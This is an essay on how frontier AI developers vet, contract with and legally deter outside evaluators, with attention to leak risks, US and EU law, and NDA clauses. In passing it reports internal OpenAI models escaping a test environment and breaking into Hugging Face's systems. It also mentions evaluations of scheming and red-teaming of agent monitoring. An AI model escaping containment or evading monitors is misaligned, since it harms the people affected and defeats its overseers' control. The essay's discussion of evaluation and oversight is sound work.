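# Vetting, nondisclosure terms and legal deterrence for outside AI researchers

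## Who the outside researchers are and what they could leak

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. Until 2026 these companies mostly let outsiders test a model through an interface much like the one customers use, often for only a few days before release. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing people from other organisations into their offices and giving them internal tools, internal documents and staff to question, so that someone outside the company could check its safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them report their conclusions.

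Giving outside researchers access to a developer's secrets means trusting people it does not employ. The worry is a leak, which here means any unauthorised transfer of protected information, whether through theft, deliberate disclosure by a researcher or an accident such as leaving a folder open. Developers already use background checks, secrecy contracts and the threat of a lawsuit on their own staff. How well those tools work on outsiders depends a good deal on who the outsiders are.

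### Five legal ties to the developer

An outside researcher is anyone who studies a developer's models or practices but is not its employee. These researchers' legal positions differ considerably.

Contracted evaluators work for an organisation that the developer engages to test its models, usually remotely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists several such organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much substantial work an AI system can do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Irregular tests cyber capabilities. The developer typically signs the main contract with the organisation, which employs the researcher. The developer can therefore hold the researcher to its terms only through the organisation, unless it also has each person sign an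 agreement.

Embedded evaluators usually work under the same chain of contracts, but in a different place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrangement by the evaluator's access to systems, staff and non-public information, which is comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.) This definition of "employee-like access" doesn't cover whether evaluators have obligations like those of employees.

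Academics and fellows come in through access programmes, which give approved applicants some model access for a research project. Their employer, if they have one, is typically a university that may have no contract with the developer beyond the programme's terms. Bug-bounty participants have even looser ties to the developer. They look for flaws in return for a reward, generally under published rules that they accept by taking part, and often without the backing of an institution.

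Government testers are public servants, so a developer can negotiate what they see but does not set the rules they work under. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

### What each can see

Researchers commonly sort access to a model into three levels, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. With black-box access, a researcher sends the model prompts and reads its responses, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the researcher also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the researcher access to the whole system,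 including its internal activity as it runs and the ability to retrain it.

A developer can give researchers white-box access without giving them a copy of the model. Researchers can run white-box tools through an interface while the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) stay on the developer's servers. Keeping the weights there matters because anyone who copies them can run the model.

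The three levels also describe only access to a model, while an embedded evaluator mostly has access to a company. Monitoring dashboards, incident reports, staff interviews and messaging channels are not on the scale from black box to white box. An evaluator working in the developer's office can even have less model access than a remote tester. In the summer of 2026, for example, investigators visiting OpenAI could not query the model whose behaviour they had come to investigate.

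### Four assets, and how each gets out

Weights are a developer's most valuable asset and in one respect the easiest to guard. A frontier model's weights make up a file far too large to memorise, so leaking them requires copying, which a developer can restrict, log or physically block. But a weights leak cannot be undone. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors combined with inadequate protections. The leak was an accident on Meta's part, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately.

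Training methods, by contrast, include the choice of data, the order of training steps and the tricks that make a large run succeed. Much of this fits in one person's head, where no exit search will find it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. The concern is practical, since METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

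METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously developers take the risk of leaks. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained confidential material that could help rival companies move faster. By Anthropic's own account, then, the evaluators had learned things a competitor could use.

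Even with grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, as Charnock and colleagues note. The evaluator infers these secrets from data the developer chose to supply, without being given a document or told anything in confidence.

Outside researchers could leak what an unreleased model can do, and one sentence to a journalist or an investor would be enough. This information usually stops being secret on launch day. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they needed to keep what they learned secret only briefly. Embedded evaluators may see models during training or in internal use, when release is further off or not planned, so what they learn stays sensitive for longer.

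Damaging safety findings differ from other sensitive information because the outsider often produces them. A developer can keep an evaluator away from the weights and most training documents, but it can keep the evaluator from knowing their own findings only by not commissioning the work. Leaking these findings can do two kinds of harm. A list of methods for getting past a company's safeguards would help an attacker. A record of alarming model behaviour might embarrass the company without helping any attacker, and a researcher could sincerely believe that the public ought to have it, which someone who passes training secrets to a competitor can rarely claim.

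Any of the four can also leak through the outsider's own computers, even if no one is disloyal. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill on it. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it counted both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

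### Which access carries the most risk

The fullest attempt to map all this is a report by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and a set of consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues say their views are not necessarily Google's, but Google is one of the companies whose access rules are at issue.

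They name seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the development process to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: someone with access alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor or disabling a safety control.
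- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through error or poor protection.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an evaluator's login and uses it.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays live after the authorised period and an adversary exploits it.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the harm someone might then do with the model's capabilities. The authors rate each combination of heading and kind of access. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is limited or indirect.

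Their headline result is that write access to a model's internals, the power to change weights or safety controls, carries the most risk. Querying the model, and seeing evaluation data and results, carry the least overall. That ranking, though, covers every category, and tampering with a model is not leaking it. Three columns deal directly with information getting out, and they give a different order:

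| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | medium | low | low |
| Model internals, read only | high | medium | high |
| Model internals, write | medium | not rated | medium |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | not rated | not rated | medium |
| Training data | not rated | high | high |
| Evaluation data and results | not rated | medium | high |
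| Connected tools and software | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium |

Read access poses a greater risk of leaks than write access. Evaluation results are among the safest items overall, but they rate high for accidental exposure, and practically every outside evaluator has them, whatever else the developer withholds.

None of this measures how often outsiders leak. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Not all of their examples involve evaluators. The main example for capability reconstruction is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. LLaMA is the only example in which a developer deliberately gave outside researchers a model and its weights became public.

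### Embedded work so far

The practice is less than a year old. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, with Anthropic's consent. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues count this as the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer.

The next one followed an accident in which internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days onsite at OpenAI investigating it. They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also lists a separate exercise at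 OpenAI, published on October 22, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring.

Until September, embedded evaluation had involved a handful of people for a few weeks. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with a similar pledge, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates to September 12. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, announced that the company and the consultancy each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary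 commitments from the same month, promised, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge, saying on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace and have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

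OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on matters such as onsite security, conflicts of interest and publication. Each project has a limited duration and a defined subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks onsite reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

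Whether this honours Altman's pledge is disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but he praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Developers will have less freedom to turn all outsiders away. The pledge in the White House Accord is voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. In the EU, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Compliance auditors may need much less than employee-like access, but more outsiders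 will still be handling developers' confidential material.

### The case for withholding access

Developers' caution has reasons behind it. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, accept that onsite evaluators are likely to meet more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by chance. Hurel and colleagues describe developers who restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators who consequently lack the information they need. The argument behind such restrictions tends to stay implicit. Written out, it has two premises and two inferences:

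1. Background checks, contracts and careers bind a developer's employees to secrecy. The company looked into them before hiring them, they signed its terms, and a leak could cost them their job and their prospects in the industry.
2. The same things bind outside researchers less. The developer did not hire them, may have a contract only with their institution, and does not control their pay or promotion. Part of this slack is deliberate: Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially.
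3. Outside researchers are therefore likelier to leak than employees with the same access.
4. Developers should therefore withhold that access from them.

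## Background checks and other vetting

The case for withholding access starts from a claim about employees: the developer looked into them before hiring them. That process is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and ties before and during access. It has five parts:

- Identity verification: is this person who they claim to be?
- Criminal and employment history: does the person have convictions, and are the jobs and degrees on the CV real?
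- Sanctions and nationality screening: does the law restrict what this person may receive?
- Conflict-of-interest checks: does the person have money, work or relationships that pull against the assignment?
- Monitoring after access begins: what does the person do with it?

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they vet anyone, and even less about how they vet outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, has three sentences on insider threats. According to these, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors for anomalous activity. The framework doesn't explain what the screening looks for, what would disqualify someone or whether OpenAI repeats the check. A separate section on outside experts, including independent evaluators, doesn't mention screening them.

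The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is somewhat more specific. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to background checks, or another measure that achieves the same end, for employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage that access. An embedded evaluator who reads incident reports and interviews staff but can't obtain access to the weights could fall outside this commitment, even if the developer classes evaluators as contractors. The Code's criteria for external evaluators are expertise, suitable information-security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential material, and do not include a personal background check. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused.

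Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what criminal or employment checks, if any, embedded evaluators must pass. Companies disclose more about identity checks, at least in their access programmes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives security researchers more permissive models after vetting that Hurel and colleagues describe as based on identity and trust. For a 2025 bounty on its biological safeguards, OpenAI invited researchers it had already vetted and took applications from others, who had to describe their affiliation and experience. Participants in ordinary security bounties have to disclose much less, because they attack products that any customer can use. The terms of these bounties usually exclude people the company cannot pay under US sanctions.

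RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the question of who sets such tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. The developer doesn't always make these decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Trump administration screen the users of a new model, as Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026).

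Anthropic's conflict-of-interest conditions, which rule out equity and financial dependence, protect the credibility of the findings but do much less to prevent leaks. The most likely buyer of a developer's secrets is a rival, so a check meant to prevent leaks has to cover ties to rivals.

Monitoring is the part of vetting that is easiest to apply equally to insiders and outsiders. OpenAI limits interface access to model weights to authorised people, reviews their permissions regularly and monitors their use. METR's team at Anthropic works on company equipment, so Anthropic could monitor the team as it monitors employees, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, making credentials expire automatically and looking for dormant evaluator accounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, separating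 them physically from unrelated work and limiting what they can take offsite.

Both groups also recommend vetting people, but give little detail. Hurel and colleagues list "security screening of personnel" as a control against model theft and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for it, but they don't define it. Their procedural controls against capability reconstruction, which requires knowledge but no stolen file, are need-to-know approval and a review of the evaluator's queries. They don't list screening for this threat, even though it involves the knowledge an embedded evaluator is most likely to carry away.

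### What the law lets a developer ask

Most American rules on background checks protect people who are applying for a job, and outside researchers usually aren't.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act governs reports that an employer buys from a screening firm. The employer must give the person a separate written notice and get written permission. Before rejecting the person because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. These duties apply to reports for "employment purposes". Staff at the Federal Trade Commission have read that phrase to include contractors and volunteers, but some federal courts have limited it to employees. A developer that wants a report on somebody else's employee needs a different lawful ground, and the person's written instructions are the safest one.

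California restricts criminal history checks further. Under its Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more employees may not ask about convictions until it has made a conditional job offer. To withdraw the offer because of a conviction, it must weigh the offence, the time since and the nature of the job, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. Screening firms in the state generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. The state law's rules are hard to apply to visiting evaluators, who never receive a job offer from the developer. San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has its own ordinance, which defines employment more broadly to include contracted work and training with or without pay.

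Asking about nationality is riskier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids them to prefer citizens over certain other groups, such as refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. Export rules don't give employers a general exemption from these laws. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle federal allegations that its export-compliance checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

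Contractors also have some protection against discrimination. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era federal statute, forbids race discrimination in making contracts, and federal courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have applied it to citizenship discrimination. Section 51.5 of California's Civil Code forbids businesses to refuse a contract because of national origin, citizenship or immigration status, but it doesn't cover employment.

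| Rule | Employees and job applicants | Self-employed contractors | Visitors who work for another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | yes | disputed | binds their own employer |
| California Fair Chance Act | yes | generally no | binds their own employer |
| San Francisco ordinance | yes | yes | binds their own employer; developer's duty unclear |
| Title VII (national origin) | yes | no | mainly binds their own employer |
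| Immigration and Nationality Act (citizenship) | yes | no | binds their own employer |
| Section 1981 | yes | yes | possibly |
| California Civil Code, Section 51.5 | no | yes | possibly |
| Sanctions and export rules | yes | yes | yes |

EU data-protection law allows an organisation to process criminal-conviction records only under official control or where legislation specifically permits it. This limit applies whatever the job status of the person being vetted. The UK has a similar rule, and most people there needn't disclose spent convictions. However, anyone in England or Wales can request a basic certificate of their own unspent convictions and give it to the developer, which is probably the simplest lawful check available for a British evaluator.

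### Export rules and foreign nationals

US sanctions bar companies from dealing with listed people in any capacity, so even a volunteer needs a sanctions check. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign for this purpose, and information that is already public isn't controlled.

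Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched these rules on June 12, 2026, when he ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. His letter, quoted by RUSI, covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Freifeld reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use or obtain the models. Instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* recounts.

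Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis. The regulations tie the military-intelligence provisions to specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use them for a worldwide licence requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick also did something new by applying laws about technology transfer to people who were merely using a model. The administration relaxed the order in late June and lifted it on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

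For those eighteen days or so, vetting made no difference, because the order covered foreign employees whom Anthropic had screened and trusted for years as well as subscribers it did not know.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule and removed the classification for weights through a new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU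 Remote Access*, 2026).

As of December 2026, a developer no longer needs a licence under that classification before a foreign evaluator can examine weights. Other export controls still apply, including those on military-intelligence uses and users, and the Commerce Department could write another letter like Lutnick's. A cautious developer will therefore want to know each researcher's citizenship and residence status even when it doesn't currently need a licence. It should collect that information only for export compliance and keep it from whoever chooses the researchers, since using it to prefer Americans could break the discrimination rules above.

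### Vetting by proxy

Most embedded evaluators already have an employer, so the developer can avoid much of this by having that organisation check its own staff and assure the developer that it has done so. The developer then examines how the organisation hires, how it protects data and what it does when an employee leaves. Hurel and colleagues' proposal for a mandatory "security posture" assessment of evaluators before access begins would work this way, as do the EU Code's criteria for external evaluators.

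Having an evaluator's employer run the background check, rather than the AI developer, suits employment law because the employer owes the person notices and a chance to respond. It also protects the evaluation. A developer that can reject individuals based on a private background file can reject those it finds troublesome, and outsiders could not tell these rejections from legitimate ones. Evaluators who work with several developers also do not have to give each one their personal history.

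When an evaluator vets its own staff, the developer has to rely on the evaluator's word. An evaluation nonprofit with a few dozen staff may have no security department, and it has a strong incentive to get its own people approved. "We vet our employees" can mean anything from a glance at a passport to a months-long inquiry. This proxy vetting would be more reliable if developers and evaluators agreed on a minimum check and an independent auditor sampled the records. Hurel and colleagues call for shared security standards of this sort, which would at least make clear what an evaluator's assurance means.

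A developer can't avoid discrimination law by asking a proxy such as METR to send someone else. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long held that a client firm can be liable if it gets a contractor to remove a worker because of national origin.

### How much a check can tell

Even a decent check produces mostly false alarms when the problem it screens for is rare. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people apply for access and 2 of them would leak. A check that catches half the leakers flags 1 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 998 applicants, that adds about 50 people. Only 1 of the about 51 people flagged would leak.

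In terms of probability, a flag raises the chance that a given applicant would leak from 0.2% to about 2%:

(0.5 × 0.002) / (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.02

A pass is also weak evidence. One leaker remains among the 949 people who passed, so the chance that a given person is a leaker falls from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 950. For even half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest applicant in 1,000.

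Nobody knows what share of outside researchers would leak, but false alarms matter even for small teams. If a check wrongly flags 5% of honest people, it has about a one-in-four chance of flagging at least one member of an honest team of six evaluators. If a flag means rejection, the developer loses specialists who are hard to replace. A developer might accept fifty wrongful refusals to prevent one theft of model weights, because the theft could never be reversed. That trade is much harder to justify for evaluators who will never have access to the weights, so for them a flag ought to lead to a closer look or a narrower assignment.

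The 50% detection rate in the example may well be too high. Psychologists have spent decades studying integrity tests, questionnaires meant to identify applicants likely to steal or break rules. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled the research and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and counterproductive behaviour at work. The correlation was 0.42 when workers reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Employers miss a lot of misconduct, so the lower figure may understate the tests' value, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct between people.

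Criminal records also seem to be a weak guide. Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018), in *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, studied sales and customer-service workers. Misconduct dismissals were slightly more common among workers with a record, but only in sales jobs. Workers with a record were also much less likely to quit.

Research on actual insiders also suggests that an arrest record is a poor warning sign. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in the United States and found that 30% of the saboteurs had a previous arrest. Arrests are similarly common among young Americans in general. *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample* (Brame, Turner and colleagues, 2012) estimated that police had arrested between 25% and 41% of them by the age of 23.

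A deeper problem is that people may decide to abuse their access only after they have been vetted. The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), by the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, reviewed more than 120 British cases and found that only 6% involved someone who had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access. Most of the rest decided to do it later. The Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI secrets joined the company in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, started copying files in 2022, so even a flawless check in 2019 might have found nothing.

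A pre-access check is less likely to become outdated for an evaluator who stays three weeks than for an employee who stays ten years, because debts, grievances and loyalties have less time to change. Outsiders may therefore pose less risk in this respect, provided the developer or the evaluator's employer repeats the check before each new assignment. But none of these studies looked at AI evaluators, and someone who steals from a till may have little in common with someone who passes training methods to a competitor.

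Identity checks deserve more confidence, if done properly. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a remote software engineer after a background check and four video interviews. The new employee was a North Korean operative using a stolen American identity, and the background check came back clean because it covered the identity's real owner. KnowBe4's monitoring detected malware soon after the employee's work laptop arrived. Matching the employee's face to an identity document in person would have taken little effort by comparison, and embedded evaluators have to turn up in person anyway.

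### Three applicants

Background checks reveal little about a 22-year-old graduate student applying to a fellowship. The developer can verify identity and enrolment in minutes, and a criminal check will probably find nothing, but most people that age would pass, including most of those who might later leak. The student also has almost no work history for a former manager to comment on, though a supervisor's reference adds some information. The developer will learn far more from watching how the student uses a limited account for a month than from anything it can find out beforehand.

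An applicant may be a researcher on a temporary visa whose parents live under an authoritarian government. Sanctions screening is straightforward unless the name is common. Export screening depends on citizenship, residence status and the material in question, though the abolished classification for model weights has imposed no licence requirement since November. Family abroad is the harder issue, because a foreign government could threaten relatives to get information. Government clearance investigators look into such ties, but a private company has little ability to verify them and no reliable way to estimate how likely they are to lead to coercion. Refusing everyone from that country would exclude many honest people and invite a discrimination claim, and it would miss American citizens with relatives there. Measures that make coercion less useful, such as keeping files on the developer's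 premises and limiting what any one visitor sees, can apply to every evaluator regardless of citizenship.

The third applicant, a respected evaluator who spends one day a month advising a rival developer, would probably pass every check on identity, history and nationality. Vetting would reveal the conflict of interest only if it included a direct question about outside work and the evaluator answered honestly. The advisory role may be lawful and even public. The developer could ask the evaluator to give it up, keep them away from anything the rival would value, or use the contractual cooling-off periods that Charnock and colleagues suggest, which bar a person from certain work for a time after access ends.

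The adviser has the clearest route of the three for passing on valuable knowledge, perhaps without meaning to. Yet someone running a conventional background check would worry most about the foreign researcher and least about the adviser. Organisations present the same difficulty. METR has worked inside two competing developers, and a rule against any contact with rivals would exclude the most experienced evaluators.

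### Evaluators' beliefs and connections

In September 2026 critics of the existing evaluation groups raised different concerns, about evaluators' beliefs and personal ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered these groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has worked extensively to reduce risks from AI. They also pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

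METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and its spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

The critics have a point about evaluators' relationships. A spouse's board seat or a recent employer can influence an evaluator's conclusions and create an informal route for leaks, however expert the evaluator is. If the field is so small that everyone has such ties, evaluators have all the more reason to declare them. A good disclosure rule would also cover positions still under discussion, to prevent later disputes about when someone joined a board.

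The case for vetting evaluators' beliefs is weaker. An evaluator who thinks AI could kill everyone may read ambiguous evidence as alarming or feel justified in leaking a frightening result, but one who thinks the danger is nonsense may err in the other direction. No study shows that effective altruists are more likely to leak. A developer can't reliably check what someone believes, and if it could reject people for their opinions about AI risk, it could choose examiners who share its own. California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or affiliations. Whether effective altruism counts as political is debatable, and the law wouldn't clearly protect a visiting evaluator, but it is a fair guide to what vetting shouldn't ask about.

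"Ties to effective altruism" can mean a financial interest, or only attending meetings or agreeing with a philosophy, so vetting has to distinguish between the two. A grant, a salary or a seat on a funder's board is a financial interest, which the evaluator can document and the developer can manage, usually by moving one person off one task.

Replacing the current evaluators wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that also evaluates AI systems, works for clients with their own interests. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. This would remove the concern that evaluators are too friendly with the company they examine, but it would give a direct competitor access to each developer's unreleased work.

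## Nondisclosure agreements and control over publication

The case for withholding access also relies on the secrecy terms that employees sign. Outside researchers sign such terms too, and some restrict publication about as strictly as an employee's do. The terms are usually set out in a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of information promises to keep it secret and to use it only for a stated purpose. An NDA binds only those who agree to it, so it doesn't bind a journalist who receives a leaked document, and it may not bind an evaluator if only the evaluator's employer signed.

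### The working clauses

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test models before release. The excerpts use both "Supplier" and "Researcher" for the tester, so they probably come from more than one contract.

What a tester may disclose depends mostly on how the agreement defines confidential information. OpenAI's definition covers anything about its business, technology or research that the tester receives or gets access to while doing the job. It also covers the tester's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. It excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had or that someone else lawfully passed on.

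This definition covers much more than the material OpenAI gives testers. If a tester discovers that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, that discovery is OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody at OpenAI knew it. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish, so some findings stop being confidential once the model launches. But testers often work with early versions, or with "helpful-only" versions that answer any request because they lack the usual safety training. OpenAI doesn't normally release either kind, so findings made with them can stay confidential long after the finished product is released.

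A permitted-use clause limits what the recipient may do with information, even if they don't share it. OpenAI's testers may use the information only to perform their services. Another contract excerpt lets them use their own work for research, teaching and academic publication, provided the use isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. In some of these contracts the tester keeps the rights to its work, while in others OpenAI licenses them back to the tester.

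Use restrictions are awkward for evaluators who visit several developers. Suppose an evaluator learns at one company that a monitoring method fails, then checks for the same weakness at a rival. The evaluator has disclosed nothing but has arguably used the first company's information for a purpose it didn't permit. Some commercial NDAs contain a "residuals" clause, which lets recipients use whatever they retain in unaided memory. A developer worried about its training methods would be rash to agree to one, because a visitor can remember those methods and use them elsewhere. But evaluators will do worse work if they aren't allowed to apply what they learned on earlier jobs.

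Under OpenAI's terms, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time to withhold a fact about one model's abilities. The time limit may never apply to a training method, and a researcher who wants to mention the method in year three has to judge whether it is still a trade secret.

The published excerpts don't cover returning data, reporting a breach or remedies, though commercial NDAs usually do. A return clause requires the recipient to hand back or destroy copies when the work ends, and often to certify in writing that this was done. The clause matters more when the data is on the recipient's own computers. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* has consultants supply their own equipment, which Anthropic may have no way of inspecting. METR's team at Anthropic uses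 company machines, so it should have much less to return.

Breach-notice clauses require the recipient to report a leak promptly, and their effect depends on whether they cover suspected leaks or only confirmed ones. METR believes that neither of its two security incidents in 2026 exposed sensitive information, so a duty limited to confirmed leaks wouldn't have required it to report either one. An early warning probably helps a developer more than a later lawsuit, because the developer can still cancel credentials and check its logs.

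A developer that learns of a planned disclosure can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding it. Many NDAs state that any breach would cause irreparable harm, which American courts usually look for before granting an injunction. The statement helps the developer but doesn't bind the judge, and American judges are wary of orders that stop speech in advance. After a leak, an injunction can still restrain the researcher, but it can't remove model weights from a file-sharing network.

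To recover damages, the developer has to prove its loss. If a rival's model improves six months after a training method leaks, for example, the developer must show how much of the improvement came from the leak. Free speech is a weaker defence than researchers might hope. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't bar a damages claim against newspapers that had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret.

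The parties can avoid the problem of proof by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages. California courts generally enforce a liquidated damages clause in a commercial contract unless the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. English courts refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. A developer could therefore justify a large sum for leaked weights more easily than the same sum for any breach. The clause is of little use if nobody on the other side can pay.

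### Secrecy, criticism and permission to publish

Secrecy duties, non-disparagement clauses and publication review restrict different things, although people often call any contract that keeps someone quiet an NDA. For example, an evaluator who wants to write that a company's monitoring is poor could face a different restriction under each.

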